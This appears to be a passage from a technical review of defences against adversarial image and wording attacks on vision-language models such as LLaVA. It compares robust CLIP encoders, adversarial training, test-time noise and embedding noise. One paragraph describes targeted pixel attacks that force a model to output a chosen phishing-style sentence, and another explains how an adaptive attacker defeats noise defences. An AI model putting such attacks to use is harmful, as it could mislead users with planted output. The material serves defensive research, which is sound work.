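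Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's weaker result to the requirement that it stay close to CLIP's embeddings. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs while the other encoder was trained on a far larger collection of image-text pairs. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, without the requirement, scored only 10.12% under the strong attack. That encoder is also a smaller network, but its low score suggests that removing the requirement isn't enough to make an encoder robust. Large-scale training on attacked images paired with text seems to matter more.

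Malik and colleagues got a similar ranking from a test that needed less compute, which they ran before building any full model. They fitted a single linear layer to convert each encoder's vectors into CLIP's, then attacked the images and checked whether CLIP's text vectors still classified them correctly. Two large encoders with adversarial image-text pre-training did well, and the encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

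### Adversarial training behind the encoder

The rows with adversarially trained later layers are the closest parallel to VILLA and MANGO in current models. In both cases, the encoder stays fixed and only the layers after it are trained on perturbed vectors. The main difference is that Malik and colleagues perturbed the pixels, with three PGD steps and a limit of 4/255, while VILLA and MANGO perturb the vectors directly.

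With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points and cut accuracy under the simple attack by more than half. Accuracy under the strong attack remained at zero. This is probably because the attacked vectors no longer carry enough usable information about the image. If an attack makes the vectors for an image of a dog resemble those of a different scene, training the language model to answer "dog" teaches it to rely less on the image.

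With the robust encoder, the same training added 4.3 points under the strong attack. The four datasets have 2,000 questions in total. If the two models differed on a third of them, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Letting the encoder change during this stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because the encoder lost some of its earlier robustness.

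The robust encoder lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points, or by 5.1 points when combined with adversarial training. On VQA v2 alone, the combination lowers it by 7.8 points. The best-defended model still loses almost two fifths of its accuracy under the strong attack.

Two further experiments support the view that the weakness lies in the encoder. Attacks computed for a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder had almost no effect on models with robust encoders, even though they all used the same kind of language model. On VQA v2, such an attack lowered one robust model's accuracy only from 68.0% to 67.7%. Malik and colleagues also built a model with two encoders, one robust and one ordinary. Under the simple attack, its average accuracy was 15.9%, compared with 32.1% for the model with only the robust encoder. The language model evidently couldn't learn to ignore the fooled encoder.

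Malik and colleagues also used 25 photographs to test whether an attacker could make the models write a chosen sentence, such as "Please Reset Your Password", instead of a caption. These attacks almost always succeeded with the ordinary encoder. FARE resisted some of them at 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while the models with the adversarially pre-trained encoder largely resisted them at both levels.

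### Random noise at test time

Adding random noise to the image just before the model answers takes much less computation than retraining an encoder. For LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, this raised accuracy under the strong attack from near zero to a level comparable to the robust models, and it hardly affected accuracy on clean images. Changing the prompt, for example by adding a warning that the image might be altered, helped very little.

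Random noise helps because it disrupts the precise pattern that an attacked image depends on. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 and hardly changed, because the noise had little to correct.

This defence depends on the attacker not knowing exactly what happens to the image. It still worked when the attack averaged over many random draws of the noise, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't protect against an attacker who knows the whole procedure and adapts to it. A developer could use it alongside other defences, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

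### What embedding noise can defend

Training on embedding noise is best suited to defending against an attacker who can change the embeddings directly. In the FreeLB experiments on text, this training reduced how much a long search could raise the loss near a test sentence. The protection is empirical and not guaranteed. It also applies only to small changes, and an attacker with access to a model's internal vectors would have little reason to keep the changes small.

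Attacks on the wording are harder to defend against with embedding noise. Even replacing a word with its nearest neighbour moves the embedding much further than VILLA's gradient steps did on VQA. MANGO's noise may move it far enough, but nothing directs that noise towards real words. The defence is also hard to test, because automatic attacks often change what a question means. Li and colleagues tried three such attacks on VQA questions. Translating a question into another language and back succeeded 11.6% of the time, and substituting synonyms succeeded 1.4% of the time. The third attack succeeded 88.6% of the time, but it only worked on questions longer than ten words, about 5% of the sample.

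Embedding noise could help against pixel attacks if the model has a robust encoder. The 4.3-point gain shows that the later layers can still learn something in that setting, and adding noise directly to the vectors would avoid computing attacks through the encoder. The noise would have to be much larger than VILLA's, because attacks still move the robust encoder's vectors by about a third of their length. Nobody has shown that it would give the same gain, and image classifiers trained on generator noise remained weak against attacks, though they coped better with everyday corruptions. With an ordinary encoder, the noise would have to be about as long as the vectors themselves, which would destroy much of the information the model needs to answer the question.
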